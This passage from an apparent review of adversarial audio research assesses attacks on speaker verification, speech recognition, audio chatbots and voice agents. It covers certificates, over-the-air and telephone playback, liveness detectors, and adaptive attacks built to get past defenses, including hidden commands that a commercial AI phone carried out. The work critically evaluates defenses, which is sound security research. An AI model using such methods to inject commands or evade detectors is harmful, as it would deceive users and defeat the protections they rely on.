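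The 8.3% result therefore depends on the quality of the attack, like any other test result. To get gradients past the agent's audio codec, the attack used a shortcut similar to the one that made neural codecs look too strong in Prescott and colleagues' experiments. It worked well on the undefended agent, but a better gradient might do more damage to the defended one. A survey that listed both versions in a single row could easily give the false impression that the proof covers the version in use.

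### Changes outside the guarantee

Many changes that people would hardly notice are very large in ℓ2 distance. For example, delaying a steady one-second, 500-hertz tone with an amplitude of 0.1 by one sample, or 1/16,000 of a second, changes the waveform by an ℓ2 distance of about 1.75. That is almost 140 times the radius of 0.0128 from the earlier example, although the tone sounds the same. The system may handle the delay correctly, but the certificate does not guarantee this.

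Filtering causes the same difficulty, so these guarantees do not cover signal-processing attacks, and neither do most tests. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), strong room echo, which adds many delayed copies of the speech to itself, raised the word error rate of some current speech recognition models with no attacker involved.

Researchers can also build certificates for changes other than small additions. *General Lipschitz* (Oseledets, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2024) does this for image transformations, including blurring and shifting, which resemble filtering and delay in audio. It describes these certificates as more complicated to construct than those for small additions. Korzh and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *General Lipschitz*, think their method for speaker identification could be extended to such transformations, but so far it certifies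 only additive changes.

An attack on the microphone happens before there is a digital recording to certify. Olivier and Raj mention an early attack that sends commands by ultrasound, which people can't hear. If the microphone turns the ultrasound into a recorded command, the smoothed system will process it like any other input.

A certificate guarantees only that small changes to a recording will not change the system's answer, not that the answer is correct. A cloned voice is a new recording rather than a small change to a certified one. If the system mistakes the clone for the real speaker, that wrong answer can receive a certificate too.

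Whether a certificate covers the right changes depends on the attacker. Someone who tampers with a recording that other people will hear has a reason to keep the changes small, so a guarantee about small changes addresses that threat if the radius is large enough. A caller to a bank's automated phone line can play any audio and doesn't have to start from a genuine recording. A certificate would give the bank a precisely defined set of changes instead of a list of resisted attacks, but attackers would have no reason to stay within that set.

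## Tests over the air, over the telephone and on products

Most of the experiments described so far supplied attack audio as a file. An attacker who faces a smart speaker or a bank's phone line has to play the sound instead. If x is the original recording and δ the attacker's change, the microphone picks up roughly

y = h ∗ (x + δ) + n

where n is background noise and h describes how the loudspeaker, room and microphone shape the sound. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which here adds delayed, weaker copies of the sound (echo) and makes some frequencies louder than others. Distance matters because the attack gets quieter while the noise does not. In the open, each doubling of distance costs about 6 decibels. A phone network compresses the speech, and Abdullah and colleagues list static, lost packets and uneven delays as further damage.

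Playback damages small optimized changes most. Kamel and colleagues write that a timing error of less than a millisecond can ruin a change of under 0.002 per point. Replayed and synthetic voices generally survive playback better, though recording devices may amplify traces that could make them detectable.

### How much playback weakens an attack

Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, measured how much playback through the air weakens attacks on speaker verification. They used projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.01 to make four models accept an impostor as a chosen speaker. In a soundproof studio, they played the attack recordings through three loudspeakers to three phones 0.3 meters away. When fed in directly as files, the attacks always worked on the model they were computed for. After playback, the success rate stayed at 100% for the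 three models that use fixed features based on human hearing, but fell to 33.5% for RawNet, which learns its own features from the waveform.

The team then trained a network to imitate playback and included it in the search, which raised the success rate against RawNet to 66.9%. The rate ranged from 40.4% to 83.8% across pairs of loudspeakers and phones, so the choice of devices could roughly double the measured success rate.

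*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect from preparing an attack for playback. The researchers built noises that made the chatbot Qwen2-Audio respond as if it had heard "Hey Qwen". The noises worked every time when given to the model as files. When a laptop played them and an iPhone recorded them, the success rate was zero, but it rose to 100% when the search for the noises allowed for time shifts, background noise and missing frequency bands.

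Some attacks need no such preparation. Liao and colleagues played the output of their speech recognition attack through a loudspeaker and recorded it with smartphones. The word error rate was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for ordinary speech played the same way. The ordinary speech is an important control because playback itself causes errors. Liao and colleagues have not yet compared different rooms or distances.

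### Does resistance to files carry over?

Lan and colleagues argue that a defense that stops attacks delivered as files (over-line) should also stop them over-air and over-telephone. A file reaches the system without loss, while air and phone networks degrade the attack.

There is a sound argument behind this. Anyone who can submit files could play an attack, record it and submit the recording. If there are no restrictions on the files, an over-line attacker can deliver everything that an over-air attacker can, so the worst-case success rates against a defense D satisfy

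R\*(D, over-air) ≤ R\*(D, over-line)

Over-line tests give only a lower bound on how well the strongest over-line attack can do, so they don't limit how well an attack could do in playback. A defense that stopped three attacks over-line may still fail against a fourth designed for playback.

Over-line tests also usually allow only small changes to the files, while over-air attackers often make larger ones. In their survey, Lan and colleagues describe a team that first failed to attack speaker identification over-air. They list a success rate of 90.19% after the team accounted for the room's echo, with noise only 9.42 decibels below the speech. A test with much quieter changes would not show whether a defense could stop this attack.

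Sadasivan and colleagues provide some direct evidence for the inference. They tested three simple defenses against one of their "Hey Qwen" noises, both as the original file and as the iPhone's recording of it. The entries are attack success rates:

| Defense | Original file | Recording after playback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sampling rate changed by 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Noise reduction, full strength | 70% | 0% |
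| Noise reduction, 75% strength | 100% | 100% |
| EnCodec, 1.5 to 12 kilobits per second | 0% | 0% |
| EnCodec, 24 kilobits per second | 50% | 0% |

In these tests, playback often made the attack easier to stop and never made it harder. The evidence is thin because it comes from one sound and ten random seeds for the chatbot's answer. An attack that worked one time in four would fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. Sadasivan and colleagues also don't report how well the chatbot understood ordinary requests after each defense processed them.

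Tests over a telephone line with small changes to someone else's speech give no information about attacks on the microphone. In these attacks, ultrasound or laser light can make a microphone record a command that nobody in the room hears. Abdullah and colleagues list working distances of about 1.5 meters for one ultrasound attack and 110 meters for a laser attack. The recording contains a spoken command, so a purifier designed to preserve speech may preserve the command too.

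The vocoder detector, one of the defenses in Lan and colleagues' table, classified 99.76% of recordings correctly in its original over-line test. Wang, Lei and colleagues later used it as a baseline on their own collection, in which over 90% of the attack recordings had been played through a loudspeaker. It missed 30.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 12.1% of genuine recordings. They blame the misses on the detector's reliance on one verification model, when many of the attacks targeted others. They don't separate the results by route, so it's unclear how much playback contributed.

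Their own detector had an equal error rate of 11.2%. It wrongly flagged 2.6% of genuine audiobook recordings but 19.9% of genuine YouTube recordings, which have more background noise. They did not aim any attack at this detector.

### Liveness detection and distance

Liveness detectors try to tell whether a sound comes from a person or a loudspeaker. They work only when someone plays the attack aloud, so the inference from over-line tests doesn't apply to them. The signs they rely on can fade on the way to the microphone. VoicePop, for example, detects the pops that breath makes in a nearby microphone, and Abdullah and colleagues list its working distance as 6 centimeters. That distance could suit a phone held to the mouth but not a smart speaker across the room.

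They consider a detector by Blue and colleagues more promising because it worked at 5 meters and an attacker who knew about it did not defeat it. They also estimate that a detector needs to reach about 6 meters, because an average American room measures 11 by 16 feet and a loudspeaker in the opposite corner would be almost 20 feet away. That is slightly farther than the 5 meters at which this detector worked.

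The review gives no working distance for two other liveness detectors, and no error rates for VoicePop or Blue and colleagues' detector. A working distance is hard to interpret without an error rate, since a detector could catch nearly every attack at 5 meters or only slightly more than half. An attacker who knows the limit can also move the loudspeaker farther away.

### Knowing the room and knowing the defense

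An attacker can prepare for playback without knowing anything about the defense. Sadasivan and colleagues built their noise to survive playback in a room but not to survive EnCodec, so EnCodec's success against it is a non-adaptive result. They expected an attacker who knew about such defenses to adapt. Their own experiments supported this, because noises survived time shifts only when they had been built with them. The adaptive attack that Prescott and colleagues designed for neural codecs supports the same expectation for EnCodec.

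An attacker who wants to cause transcription errors and prepares for both the room and a purifier g would maximize

E[L(f(g(h ∗ (x + δ) + n)), y)]

where f is the speech recognition model, L is the loss, y now stands for the words actually spoken, and the average covers many possible rooms and noises. Leaving out g gives an attack that is ready for the room but ignores the defense. Leaving out h and n gives an adaptive attack that may not survive playback.

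Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested *FraudWhistler*, a detector of attacks on speaker recognition systems, over the air and, in a separate experiment, against an attacker who knew the defense. FraudWhistler distorts each recording in several ways, for example by adding noise or echo, and checks how much the system's scores change. For the over-the-air test, they placed a loudspeaker and phones on a table 3.6 meters long and played 3,000 attack recordings. At least 97% of the attacks failed at each distance, and more than 96% failed with each phone.

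These figures count an attack as a failure if FraudWhistler caught it or if it did not fool the speaker recognition system. Even in the verification test with files, FraudWhistler flagged 87.8% of attacks, but the reported success of the defended system was 97.6%. Over the air, the undefended system also resisted more attacks as distance and noise increased. With background noise at 60 decibels, at least 95% of attacks failed without any detector, so a high score there is only weak evidence for FraudWhistler. The over-air tests reused the attacks from the file tests without rebuilding them for playback.

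For the adaptive test, Wang, Xu and colleagues included all six kinds of distortion in the attacker's search. The attack success rate reached about 75% when the noise was less than 15 decibels quieter than the speech. They still report a worst-case accuracy of 84%, because they also count an attack as caught if human listeners would notice it. FraudWhistler caught most of the quiet attacks, and 31 volunteers recognized most of the loud ones. The worst case is the noise level at which FraudWhistler and the volunteers were equally accurate, at 84%.

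An automated phone line has no human listener to make that second check. The listening test may also have been too easy. Each volunteer judged 60 recordings, all of them attacks, so someone who called every recording an attack would have scored 100%.

FraudWhistler was tested over the air and against adaptive attacks, but Wang, Xu and colleagues describe no playback in the adaptive test. A survey could correctly list both tests, and readers might wrongly assume that the adaptive attacks were played over the air.

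Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, studied voice agents, which carry out spoken requests on a phone or computer. Their attacker plays a second command while the user is talking. Their defense separates the two voices, checks whether they belong to the same person and blocks the request if the second voice seems to be giving an instruction. On a benchmark of ten attack methods, the defense cut the average success rate from 49.4% to 13.9%. Ultrasound commands still succeeded 34.0% of the time, down from 81.6%.

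The defense's main weakness is that it often blocks ordinary requests when other people are talking nearby. It wrongly blocked none of 200 ordinary requests with background noise from a station, but 14% with noise from a cafeteria and 35% from a meeting. Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful requests, which would be a nuisance in an office.

They also tested the attacks in real rooms. At half a meter from the device, the average success rate was 69% with the loudspeaker facing it and 28% with the loudspeaker at a right angle. Commands in a foreign language worked in 10 of 12 combinations of model and distance between 2 and 5 meters. The attack failed against one model at 3 meters but succeeded at 4 and 5, so single results like these are weak evidence of a safe distance.

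Liu and colleagues' figures for the defense come from the benchmark, and their physical results cover only how often the attacks succeeded. Yet they say in the abstract that the real-world experiments show the defense working reliably. They leave attackers who replay or clone the user's own voice to future work, though such attackers could defeat the comparison between speakers.

### What tests on products can show

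Liu and colleagues also attacked a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone. Twenty volunteers asked the phone about the weather and a travel route while hidden commands played. The phone carried out about 60% of the inaudible commands, and the volunteers rarely noticed them.

A success like this proves that the product was vulnerable on the day of the test. It doesn't show which defenses the phone had or which of them failed. Liu and colleagues reported the problem to the company but don't claim that the company confirmed or fixed it. A later update could also have changed the result.

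Failed attacks on products are harder to interpret. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) tests altered speech meant to protect people from unwanted transcription. The researchers played ten recordings per method to Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri. Some assistants gave no output. For the competing methods, the paper attributes most of these cases to noisy, poor-quality audio. If an attack on a smart speaker also got no response, a hidden detector might have blocked it, or the device might not have understood the sound.

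Researchers can usually separate these explanations by switching the defense off, but outsiders can't do this with a product. They can play ordinary speech under the same conditions, as Liao and colleagues did, to check that the device recognizes it properly. They can also repeat this check on different days to detect some updates. But they still can't measure how often the attack would have worked without the defense.

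Small samples add to the uncertainty. At 50 centimeters, the main method in *Whispering Under the Eaves* succeeded on five of ten recordings, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

If a vendor keeps its defense secret, outside tests are also likely to be non-adaptive. An attack that fails today may succeed once someone works out how the defense operates. The vendor can test the defense much better, since its engineers can give an attacker the full design and compare results with the defense on and off.

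### The telephone gap

In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues found no defense against attacks over the telephone. They thought such defenses deserved priority because telephone attacks were the most reliable against real surveillance systems. Two years later, Lan and colleagues' table still contained no telephone tests.

It remains unclear whether anyone has run a playback test through a live phone call. The later playback tests of FraudWhistler, the "Hey Qwen" noises, voice agents and Wang, Lei and colleagues' detector all used loudspeakers and microphones without a phone call in between. ASVspoof 5 came closer because its organizers passed some recordings through telephone codecs, but compressing a file doesn't reproduce the lost packets and uneven delays of a live call.

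Results from tests on audio files could also easily fail to hold for phone calls. A traditional line carries little sound above 3.4 kilohertz, so a detector that looks for the traces speech synthesizers leave between 4 and 8 kilohertz could work perfectly on files and have almost nothing to examine on a call. Compression also changes genuine voices, so a threshold chosen for clean recordings might reject many real customers.

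At least one attack already works over phone networks. It makes a system misidentify the speaker by removing faint parts of the speech signal that people barely need. According to Lan and colleagues, altering a single speech sound caused a misidentification 10% to 20% of the time for most sounds, and an attacker can alter several. A team claiming resistance to this attack over the telephone would have to send the attack through real calls with the defense on and off, let the attacker adapt to the defense, and measure how many genuine callers the system rejects.
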